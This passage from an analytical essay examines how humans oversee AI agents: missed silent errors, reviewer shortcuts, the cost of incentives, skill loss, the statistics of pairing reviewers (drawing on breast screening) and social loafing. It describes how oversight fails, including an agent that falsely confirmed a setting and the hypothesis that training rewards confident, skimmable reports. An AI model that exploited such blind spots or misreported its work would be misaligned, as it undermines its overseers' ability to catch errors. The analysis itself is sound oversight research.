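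Checking an agent's settings can also miss an error, because a setting can look right and have no effect. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, a scientist wanted measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that it had set this value. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent corrected the program.

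Professional developers use shortcuts that make this kind of mistake likely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents for their work, most of them several times a week. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. Most of their checking came afterwards, and they relied on four assumptions:

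- An agent that has a good plan will have followed it.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look at the code or the agent's summary will reveal any problem.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground, such as a new programming language.

The second assumption made the silent defects easy to miss. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* reasoned that the code had to be right because both sets of tests had passed. Some developers knew that tests are only as good as the cases they cover. One argued that if people took full responsibility for reviewing the test cases, nobody would need to read the code. That would move oversight to an earlier stage, where someone would have to notice that a test with a refund was missing.

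Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others checked closely when an agent changed an old and tangled system, but let it "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as practical adaptations to more material than anyone can read. That fairly describes why developers use them, but interviews cannot show how many errors get through. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' company, and they gave their agents relatively small tasks, which makes skipping live monitoring less risky than during a long run.

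Correcting an error can also be difficult. The aquarium participants who spotted the invented price still failed to get the right one. One developer stopped the agent, rewrote the instructions and started again, because an agent rarely recovered after a correction halfway through. Others pointed out that the reviewer has to read everything again after every fix, since the agent may have changed code in several places.

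In the X-ray experiments, the agents made nearly all the repairs, and the scientist made only one. The scientist caught many errors by looking at plots and asking whether the result made physical sense, while the agents more often traced problems through code and logs. The log covers one scientist at one instrument, and AI models did most of the labelling. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 sampled error histories in full.

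### What rare errors do to attention

Errors were common in all the experiments. Half of the answers in the third web study were wrong, and four of every six programming tasks had a defect. Participants could work out that errors were common. After seeing the results of the first three tasks, one programmer suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second.

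In the second half, the reviewers aimed their checks better and read the results better, but they did not check more often. About nine in ten ran at least one extra check in both halves. Practice and the warning that they had failed may each explain part of the improvement. A reviewer at work seldom gets such a warning, because nobody reports a silent error until it causes trouble.

Rare errors can lower a reviewer's hit rate in two ways. The reviewer may look less carefully and so become less able to tell errors from correct work (a lower d′). Or the reviewer may look just as carefully but want more evidence before flagging anything, because most earlier flags were false alarms. The shop employee in the first section caught 70% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct steps. If the employee flags more cautiously and false alarms fall to 1%, the hit rate drops to about 44% with no change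 in d′. Making flags less burdensome to raise might restore those lost hits, but more rest or a better display would not.

*Looks Fine to Me* offers a hint that attention fades quickly when the work looks good. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the second group contained only six people. Across the whole experiment, participants resolved about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%). The result is worth testing again but is too weak to support a rule about how long vigilance lasts.

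Studies of earlier automation found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is reliable, a pattern known as complacency, and then struggle to take over because they have lost track of what the machine is doing. Applying this to AI agents is an inference, because none of the agent studies tracked the share of errors a reviewer caught over days of work in which errors were rare.

Such a study would be slow. If 1% of steps contain an error and a reviewer checks 200 steps a day, they will see about two errors a day. If the reviewer catches about 60% of them, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 errors, or more than nine weeks of work. Somebody else also has to find all the errors the reviewer missed.

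Planting known errors would solve much of this problem. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend it as one of several ways to detect a tired reviewer, who could then take a break, change tasks or retrain. With ten planted errors a day, the estimate would take about two weeks. Planted errors also make errors less rare, which might keep people alert. But the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and the spread from 8% to 75% across six programming tasks shows how misleading a bad choice could be. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

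### Paying someone to stay alert

An employer could pay reviewers to stay vigilant, but Bastani and Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose that checking a refund carefully costs the reviewer €1 worth of effort. A careful reviewer catches 60% of errors and a careless one catches none. The shop can see whether the refund turned out right but not whether the reviewer checked it, and it pays a bonus when the refund was right.

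If the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, careful checking raises the chance of a correct result by 6 percentage points (60% of 10%). The bonus for a correct result must then be at least €16.67 to make checking worth €1 of effort to the reviewer. If the agent gets only 1% wrong, checking adds 0.6 points and the bonus must be €166.67. The shop pays the bonus on nearly every refund, since nearly all turn out correct whether anyone checks or not. The expected cost of motivating €1 of effort therefore rises from €16 to about €166 per refund.

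Each check also prevents fewer errors as the error rate falls. With an error rate of 10%, paying for careful review makes sense if a wrong refund costs the shop more than about €270. With an error rate of 1%, a wrong refund would have to cost more than about €27,700. An online shop would stop paying for careful review long before the error rate fell that low, even though the threshold at 1% would be only about €167 if the shop had to cover just the €1 of effort.

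This result depends on what the employer can observe and what the contract allows. If the shop could verify each catch and paid only for those, the bonus per catch would still rise tenfold, but the reviewer would earn it a tenth as often, so the expected cost would stay at €1 per refund. The shop would also have to penalise false alarms, or the reviewer could collect the bonus by flagging everything. The cost would also be lower if the shop could fine the reviewer for missed errors, but employment contracts rarely allow fines that large.

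The example also assumes that reviewers check only for money. Many people take pride in careful work or fear the consequences of a serious mistake, and either would reduce the bonus needed. But when the agent is reliable, the employer still learns very little from the outcome about whether anyone was paying attention. Planted errors help too, because the employer knows where they are and can reward people for finding them.

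### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Lost skill takes longer to rebuild than attention, which can recover after a break. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies build and use agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, yet they must step in when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents make this worse because the user has to pursue a goal, follow a fast stream of actions and approve requests at the same time, and may approve without reading. Over months, someone who delegates the work may also lose the knowledge needed to judge it.

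They add that approvals could create a feedback loop if developers treat them as a sign of good work when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired reviewers approve reports that are confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write such reports, which are harder to review well.

The evidence is stronger for some links than for others, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. The claim that people take shortcuts has reasonable support, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, although Passi is an author of both papers. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about loss of skill on studies of AI use in other kinds of work, users' self-reports, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay findings concern a different activity from checking an agent, and they measure brain connectivity rather than the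 ability to find errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, better programmers found more silent defects, which supports the claim that losing skill would hurt oversight. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who seldom did. With only 36 participants, who described their own habits, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also compared different people at a single time, while the claim is about change over time.

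One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users only have to evaluate the documents a search engine returns, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions while a plan is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their doubt is plausible, but the programmers who nearly doubled their success rate within one session show that reviewers can improve quickly, at least when somebody tells them what they missed.

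Mitchell and colleagues have a stronger case than those who argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They expect explanations to increase unwarranted trust, and in the third web study, people with the more helpful interface caught no more errors and felt surer about the ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to record a judgment before seeing the agent's, to do the underlying work regularly without AI, and to have no personal stake in approving the result. Nobody has yet tested whether these measures together keep the share of errors a reviewer catches from falling over months of overseeing an agent.

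## What a second reviewer adds when the two judge separately

Suppose a shop has two employees check the same steps of its AI agent without conferring, and each misses 40% of the errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the pair catches 84%. If they always miss the same errors, the pair catches 60%, no more than one employee would alone. The error correlation, r, ranges from 0 when misses are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

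### How often both miss the same error

Score a reviewer 1 for a missed error and 0 for a caught one. If both reviewers have the miss rate m, each score has variance m(1 − m), and the covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss minus m². Since r is the covariance divided by the variance,

P(both miss) = m² + r · m(1 − m).

The second reviewer therefore catches a share (1 − m)(1 − r) of the errors the first missed. With m = 0.4, that share is 60% if the two are independent and 30% if r is 0.5.

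| Error correlation r | Both miss | At least one catches | Chance of a clean 50-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 72% | 76% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 67% |

The last column uses the 50-step job from earlier, which has a 67% chance of a clean run with one reviewer. Adding a second, independent reviewer raises that chance by 18 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers halves that gain.

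### The price in false alarms

Two reviewers need a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. The shop can stop the agent if either reviewer flags a step, or only if both do. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps contain an error, and each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the 980 correct steps.

| Rule | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
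| One reviewer | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| Either flags, r = 0 | 17 | 186 | 8% |
| Either flags, r = 0.5 | 14 | 142 | 9% |
| Both flag, r = 0 | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| Both flag, r = 0.5 | 10 | 54 | 15% |

In the rows for r = 0.5, false alarms are assumed to overlap as much as misses do. Under that assumption, the "either" rule produces about 18 additional false alarms for each additional error caught, whatever the correlation. That many false alarms may be acceptable when an agent is about to make an irreversible payment, but not when it is about to run a web search.

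The "both" rule catches fewer errors than a single reviewer. With independent reviewers, it lowers the chance of a clean 50-step run from 67% to 53%. It removes most false alarms, but this benefit depends heavily on the reviewers' independence. At r = 0.5, there are 54 false alarms instead of 10, because both reviewers tend to flag the same odd-looking but correct steps.

A compromise is to ask a third person to decide whenever the two disagree. If all three reviewers were independent and of this quality, the third would be needed on 186 of the 1,000 steps. Together they would catch 13 errors and raise 27 false alarms, so about a third of the stops would be right. Compared with one reviewer, this mainly removes false alarms and catches barely more errors.

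### How much of the gain is better judgment

A lone reviewer could also catch more errors by flagging more readily. The sensitivity measure d′ shows how much of a pair's gain comes from readier flagging and how much comes from the second reviewer.

Signal detection theory assumes that every step gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. These impressions scatter around a low average for correct steps and a higher average for errors, and the reviewer flags every step above some cut-off. d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the scatter.

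The reviewer in the example, with 60% hits and 10% false alarms, has a d′ of about 1.5. If that reviewer flagged more readily, with the same d′ but 19% false alarms, the hit rate would be 74%. Two independent reviewers under the "either" rule also have a 19% false alarm rate, but their hit rate is 84%. So of the 24 points the pair adds to the hit rate, 14 come from flagging more and 10 from the second reviewer. At r = 0.5, the pair adds 12 points, and only about 4 of them come from the second reviewer.

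The shop can do better by asking both reviewers to rate how suspicious each step looks and averaging the ratings. If both are equally good, averaging leaves the distance between the two centres unchanged, while their independent noise partly cancels. The average has half the variance of a single rating, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √2 and d′ grows by the same factor, an increase of about 41%. With false alarms held at 10%, the hit rate rises from 60% to 81%. The "either" rule would reach only 71% if both cut-offs were raised to bring the pair's false alarms down to 10%, because a yes-or-no vote discards how suspicious each reviewer was.

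If the noise in the two reviewers' impressions has correlation ρ, d′ grows by a factor of √(2/(1 + ρ)). At ρ = 0.5, d′ rises by about 15% and the hit rate reaches 69%. The r in the earlier formula is the correlation between misses, which is lower than ρ because reducing impressions to yes or no loses part of what they share. In this example, an r of 0.5 implies a ρ of about 0.7, and the hit rate is then only 65%.

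Averaging can also be less accurate than relying on the better reviewer alone if the other is much weaker. With independent noise, the plain average beats the better reviewer only if the weaker one's d′ is more than about 41% of the better one's. At ρ = 0.5, it must be more than 73%. Averaging also depends on confidence ratings that track accuracy. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* felt confident about most of the silent defects they missed, so averaging their confidence might have added little. Whether reviewers gain by exchanging confidence directly depends on what they can communicate.

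### A claimed limit on combining two judgments

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to establish when a pair can beat its better member. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which a human and an AI together beat the better of the two in only 30% of cases. Their theory covers any rule that combines two answers and two confidence ratings, but not discussion that produces new answers.

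One study claims that a pair can be more accurate than its better member only if the correlation between the two members' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate judges who do little better than guessing, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. The study tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model, all classifying images. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points in accuracy over the better member. The other 1,847 gained 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

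The data support the general point that a second judge adds little when the two judges' errors are correlated, but the exact threshold is less convincing. For two judges with 80% accuracy, the published formula gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. Guo and colleagues say the formula is exact only near chance, but they illustrate it with judges who are right 75% or 80% of the time. A strict cut-off also conflicts with the averaging result, under which two equally good judges gain something at any correlation below 1, so "no gain" is better read as "a gain too small to notice".

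Guo and colleagues say the mathematics stays the same if a second human replaces the AI, and they predict that two doctors with the same training and patients may gain nothing from pooling their opinions. They did not test human pairs, but part of their argument applies to such pairs without any fitted threshold. If two people vote and a coin settles disagreements, their accuracy is the average of their individual accuracies, however correlated their judgments are. Two equally accurate reviewers therefore gain no overall accuracy from voting alone, and need confidence ratings or a third opinion to improve it.

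But overall accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally. A shop that would accept several needless stops to prevent one wrong payment can still benefit from the "either" rule far above the supposed threshold, as long as the second reviewer catches some errors the first one missed.

### Majorities and quorums in larger teams

With more than two reviewers, the shop has to choose how many flags it takes to stop the agent. This number is called the quorum, and a simple majority is one option. The table is for five independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 10% of correct steps.

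| Flags needed (of 5) | Hit rate if each catches 60% | Hit rate if each catches 40% | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 92% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 66% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 68% | 32% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 34% | 9% | 0.05% |

A quorum of two improves on a lone reviewer in both respects. But when each reviewer catches only 40% of errors, roughly the rate at which programmers resolved silent defects, a majority vote lowers the hit rate to 32%, because most of the team misses the typical error and outvotes whoever noticed it.

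*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition for a large group to gain on both hits and false alarms, which is that the quorum, as a share of the group, must lie between the members' false-alarm rate and their hit rate. In a large group of independent reviewers, the share who flag an error is close to the hit rate and the share who flag a correct step is close to the false-alarm rate, so a quorum between the two separates errors from correct steps. A majority quorum meets this condition only if reviewers catch more than half of the errors and wrongly flag fewer than half of the correct steps.

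Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the usual argument for majority voting. It holds that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time. Marshall and colleagues object that the theorem assumes only one kind of mistake. Suppose 2% of steps contain errors, and each reviewer catches 40% of errors and passes 90% of correct steps. Each reviewer is right about 89% of the time, which seems to meet the theorem's condition. But a majority vote among a very large number of these reviewers would pass every step, so it would catch no errors and still be right 98% of the time.

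People may choose sensible quorums without knowing the theory. Olson's *Bigger groups make better decisions* describes a 2013 experiment by Wolf and others, *Accurate decisions in an uncertain world*. Group members looked at a picture, voted secretly on whether it contained a predator, saw the group's result, and voted again. In each group, the quorum, meaning the share of first-round "yes" votes that moved people to vote "yes" in the second round, lay between the group's false-alarm rate and its hit rate. In the accompanying model, a group of 65 reached almost perfect accuracy when its members had a 60% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate. That accuracy depends on independent first votes. The second vote was not independent, because people saw the first result beforehand, but they had already committed to their own judgment by then.

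### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers who don't influence each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and every reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The average hit rate is 60%, as before. Both reviewers miss an easy error 1% of the time and a hard one 49% of the time, for an average of 25% instead of 16%. That gives an r of about 0.38. In general, for interchangeable reviewers who work separately, r is the variance of the miss rate across errors divided by m(1 − m).

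*Looks Fine to Me* suggests how large this effect can be. If every reviewer had the detection rates it found for the refund defect (9 of 12) and the merged gym classes (1 of 12), the errors of two separate reviewers would have a correlation of about 0.46 across these two defects. The correlation across all six defects would be lower, because these two were the easiest and the hardest. The gap between the two detection rates is also uncertain because the groups had only 12 people each.

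Another cause is a shared source of information, since a mistake in an agent-written summary can mislead everyone who relies on it. Suppose reviewers rely on such a summary 60% of the time and read the trace otherwise, and that the summary reveals half of the errors and the trace 80%. One reviewer then catches 62% of errors. When the summary doesn't reveal an error, only about a third of reviewers flag it, so a very large team voting by majority almost always follows the summary. The team therefore catches just the 50% of errors that the summary reveals, fewer than one reviewer working alone.

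This is one way adding people can hurt. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, conclude that small groups are often the most accurate. Government Executive's *More Brains Don't Always Lead to Better Decisions* (2017) reports similar research in which larger groups focused too much on certain information. In the example, a quorum of 30% would bring the very large team's hit rate back up, but giving some reviewers the trace without the summary would address the cause.

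Similar training can have the same effect, since people who learned the same checks tend to skip the same ones. Two programmers who rerun the supplied example will both miss the refund defect. A second reviewer who works differently should therefore add more than an equally skilled one who works the same way. This follows from the formula, but the agent studies did not test it.

Some hope that an AI system can be that different reviewer. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI checker can make a laboratory much safer because it doesn't tire or lose focus as people do. In one example, a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% together miss only 6%. That figure is 0.2 × 0.3, so it assumes independence. For reviewers with different miss rates, the formula becomes

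P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If their errors were correlated at r = 0.5, the person and the AI would both miss 15%, and the AI would add 5 points to the person's hit rate instead of 14. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, but expects them to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits.

Breast screening studies offer some support for combining human and AI reviewers. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, an AI system checked each set of images after two people had read it, and could send a case back for human review. This led to 24 more cancer diagnoses than double reading alone, a 7% increase, but also to 70 more women being recalled. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Swedish study by Dembrower in which one radiologist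 plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. Neither result shows that an AI model would be a good second reviewer of an AI agent, because the two may miss the same errors.

### The formula in breast screening

Breast screening is the best field test of separate reviewers, because in many European programmes two trained readers examine every woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. The task differs from reviewing an agent's decisions, but errors are similarly rare and a missed cancer is a silent error.

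*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 401,682 women whose two readers reported not seeing each other's verdict. About 1.7% had cancer, including cancers that appeared between screens or at the next one. Combining the paper's counts for first and later screens, with one misprint corrected, allows a direct test of the two rules.

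| Rule | Women with cancer flagged (of 6,856) | Women without cancer flagged (of 394,826) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 3,513 (51%) | 17,050 (4.3%) | 17% |
| Second reader alone | 3,669 (54%) | 15,364 (3.9%) | 19% |
| Either flags | 3,931 (57%) | 22,998 (5.8%) | 15% |
| Both flag | 3,251 (47%) | 9,416 (2.4%) | 26% |

The rules change the numbers in the directions the theory predicts, but the second reader adds much less than an independent one would. Two independent readers with these hit rates would together flag 77% of the cancers. The actual readers together flagged 57%, which implies that their errors had a correlation of about 0.80.

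That figure overstates the readers' shared blind spots. At least 2,504 of the cancers were found only at the next screen, and many of those may have been invisible or absent when the readers looked. If both readers cleared all of these cancers, excluding them lowers r to about 0.46. The readers would then have detected 81% and 84% of the remaining cancers individually and 90% together, compared with 97% together if their misses were independent.

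False alarms overlapped too, with a correlation of about 0.56. Quinn and colleagues warn that Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that nearly equals the correlation in these data, falls when one verdict is rare. Few healthy women get a flag, so the correlation doesn't show that readers share false alarms less than misses. But they also found that readers who recall many women tend to recall different ones, which suggests that many of the extra flags are individual noise.

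A trial in Oslo avoids the wait for the next screen by using four separate readings for each woman. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports on 24,301 women, each with two readings of ordinary mammograms and two that used a three-dimensional X-ray technique. The four readings together led to cancer diagnoses in 230 women. The two readers of ordinary mammograms found 146 and 152 of these cancers, and 175 between them. Out of 230, those are hit rates of 63%, 66% and 76%, which imply an r of about 0.51. This is close to the invented pair at the start of the section, which caught 72% at r = 0.5. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because the 230 exclude cancers that all four readings missed.

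How disagreements are resolved matters as much as the overlap. *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)* describes a screening programme that recalls a woman if any reader flags her. English centres instead send disagreements to a third reader or a group. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, examined the effect in 805,206 women from the same trial that supplied Quinn's data. According to the summary by Radiology Monthly (2019), the first reader flagged 4.76% of women and the two readers between them flagged 6.19%, but after arbitration the centres recalled only 4.08%. The second reader alone caught 627 (9%) of the 7,055 cancers detected.

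So the English system found about 10% more cancers than it would have by acting on the first reader's flags alone, and recalled about 5,400 fewer women. This comparison makes double reading look better than it is if readers look less carefully when they know a colleague will look too. The additional cancers were also more often an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue (30.5% compared with 22.0%), so their number may overstate the benefit. Arbitration can also discard a correct flag. In Quinn's data, at least 392 women with a flag from one or both readers received a cancer diagnosis only later, although some of those cancers may have developed after the flag.

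Keeping reviewers separate takes some effort. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied a Scottish service with 11 readers, where the second reader could choose to see the first one's opinion. Across 83,265 examinations, second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. British guidelines recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, which is sensible only if the novice forms an opinion before seeing the other reader's. The researchers saw no link between a pair's agreement and its cancer detection rate, but with 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs they could easily have missed one.

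For teams larger than two, the best evidence comes from a test in which 101 American radiologists separately judged 182 mammograms. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, drew random groups of these radiologists and combined their verdicts by majority, by quorum, and by a quorum that gave better radiologists more weight. On average, all three rules beat the best radiologist in the group. The gains levelled off at about nine members.

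The average radiologist had a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 34%. Groups of five could raise hits to 86% with about the same false alarms, or cut false alarms to 23% with about the same hits, depending on how many positive votes were required. If the five readers' errors had been independent, a simple majority would have produced 91% hits and 21% false alarms. As in the screening programmes, shared errors removed much of the possible gain. These were test readings with no patient waiting, and the false-alarm rate was about eight times that of the English readers, so the gains may differ in real screening. Wolf and colleagues suggest saving time by asking two radiologists first and calling on a larger group only when the two disagree.

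None of these studies gives an error correlation for people who review agents. Two reviewers of a long trace may read different parts of it, which would lower r, or rely on the same summary, which would raise it. A shop cannot work out r from its reviewers' lists alone, because the lists leave out the errors both missed. If the shop assumes independence, it can estimate how many errors both missed by multiplying the number only one reviewer found by the number only the other found, then dividing by the number both found. For the English readers, this method predicts that both missed 34 cancers, but both missed at least 421, not counting those found at the next screen. To count joint misses without assuming independence, the shop could plant known errors in runs and have two people check the same runs separately.

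## Why people who share a monitoring task may each check less

The formula for two separate reviewers assumes that each works as hard in a pair as alone. But people often put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka, in *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, cites an experiment in which people watched for brief flashes on a screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when alone. If two employees at the online shop each expect the other to read the agent's trace, the shop may pay for two reviews but get much less checking than two people would do separately.

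### How much loafing a pair can absorb

Evidence that each person checks less is not enough to show that a pair catches fewer errors than one person working alone. Suppose a lone employee catches 60% of errors, and the shop stops the agent if either of two employees flags a step. If each of the two independently catches a share h of the errors, the pair catches 1 − (1 − h)². This falls below 60% only when h is below 1 − √0.4, so each employee's share could drop from 60% to about 37% before the pair did worse than the lone employee.

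The margin is smaller if the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, or if one person alone already catches most of them. The table gives the individual hit rate at which a pair catches only as many errors as a lone reviewer, with the drop from that reviewer's rate in brackets.

| Lone reviewer catches | Break-even per member, r = 0 | Break-even per member, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% (down 44%) | 30% (down 26%) |
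| 60% | 37% (down 39%) | 48% (down 21%) |
| 80% | 55% (down 31%) | 69% (down 13%) |
| 90% | 68% (down 24%) | 83% (down 8%) |

If loafing makes each employee catch a quarter fewer errors, their individual hit rate falls from 60% to 45%. An independent pair would still catch 70% of the errors, but a pair with an error correlation of 0.5 would catch 57%, slightly less than the 60% that one person would catch alone.

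Adding people can make monitoring less reliable. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by Scott Sagan in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three are still more reliable than a single operator, but larger crews eventually do worse. If each additional employee at the shop lowered everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points, two independent reviewers would catch 70% of errors, three would catch 66% and four would catch 48%.

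### Students flying alone and in crews

Skitka compared 48 students who worked alone with 48 crews of two in a simplified flight simulation. The student in control used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced most of these events and recommended what to do. All participants knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

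In each crew, one student was the pilot and did all the steering and button-pressing. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the displays but also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six wrong instructions, each a chance for a commission error.

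Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same conclusion in a 2000 journal article.

The report gives no separate averages for crews and individuals, but the spread of the scores indicates how large a difference the experiment could have detected. If the crews had performed like independent pairs, they would have missed about 1.5 fewer of the six unannounced events than the students working alone, and a sample of this size would almost certainly have shown that difference. The experiment could easily have missed an advantage of half an event, so it rules out a large benefit from the second person but not a small one.

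The result also doesn't show that anyone loafed, because the researchers didn't record how often each student looked at the gauges. The co-pilots may have been busy with their arithmetic, or may have noticed problems without getting the pilot to act.

Skitka also tested three sets of instructions. One group was told that they could verify the aid's messages, and another that they must. A third group was also told about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group made 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. None of the instructions reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no effect on either kind of error, which suggests that a reminder on the approval screen may not improve oversight.

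In a separate experiment, Skitka told 70 students directly what an aircraft's computer and gauges indicated and how reliable each was. Given this information, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulation probably followed wrong instructions because they acted without looking at the gauges. If so, adding a second person prevents such errors only if that person looks at the gauges.

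Skitka describes a parallel simulation with professional pilots that had only two-person crews. It is apparently the study reported in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, a 2001 paper by Mosier and others. Without pilots flying alone under the same conditions, the study can show that crews make automation bias errors, but not whether they make fewer than individuals do. Later papers nevertheless cite the 2001 paper as further evidence that teams do no better than individuals.

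### Counting each person's checks

Cymek and colleagues measured how much each person checked, which Skitka could not. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, played operators in the control room of a chemical plant. Every few seconds, an automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it planned to take. Participants had to click on two readings to check a report in full. They had to order chemicals and exchange coolant at the same time.

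Participants in the paired condition met their partner and sat next to them, separated by a partition. They learned that only the team's performance would count, and that neither would see what the other had checked. The researchers counted a report as checked by the pair if at least one partner had opened both readings.

| | Full checks (of 144) | Share of reports checked |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 78% |
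| Each member of a pair | 85 | 59% |
| The two members combined | 125 | 87% |

Each member of a pair made about 25% fewer checks than people working alone (p = 0.03). Together, the pairs checked more reports than individuals did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person.

The data do not support such a strong conclusion. The pairs left 19 reports unchecked and the individuals left 32, so adding a second person cut the number by about 40%. With 36 people split between two conditions, there were probably only about nine pairs, and an experiment that small could easily fail to confirm a real benefit of this size.

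More worryingly, people working alone checked slightly more as the 48-minute session went on, while members of pairs checked slightly less. The pairs had a clear lead in the first two of twelve blocks, but it nearly vanished in most of the later ones. Reviewers who work together for months might loaf more than these participants did, though nobody can tell from such a short session.

The automated system never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results concern checking, not error detection. Cymek measured both in the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Some participants worked alone, and two other groups worked with a partner. One of the partnered groups believed that only the team's performance mattered, while the other expected individual feedback afterward.

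People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined the failures both partners found, the pairs did no better than individuals. This is the clearest evidence that loafing can eliminate the advantage of working in pairs.

By the break-even calculation, a 25% drop in each partner's detection rate would cancel the advantage of an independent pair only if people working alone found nearly 90% of the failures. Either the lone participants came close to that rate, or partners tended to miss the same failures. If one person alone catches only half of the errors, the same amount of loafing would do less damage, unless the two reviewers also missed many of the same errors.

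### Checking after somebody else

Reviewers often work one after the other, such as when a manager checks a payment that an employee has already approved. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) asked people to search images for rare targets, as radiologists do with mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 participants worked alone and 40 worked in pairs.

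When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither showed signs of loafing. The pairs found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, yet they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs again found more targets than individuals. A shorter search can thus be a sensible response to a colleague's work, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the second review is worse.

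Whether people loaf seems to depend on how good they think the first checker is. Cymek describes a study in which people proofread a document after a colleague. They spent less time and missed more errors if the colleague had been highly reliable, but not if the colleague had been less reliable. In another study, people looked for flaws in images of a metal part, and some heard beforehand that the first inspector was highly experienced. This made no difference to how many flaws they found, probably because the first inspector caught only 66% of the flaws and everyone could see that some remained.

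People can also loaf when no other task needs their time. In a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors who could see a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less, but didn't put more effort into the work that was theirs alone. The pairs still found more defects than individuals did.

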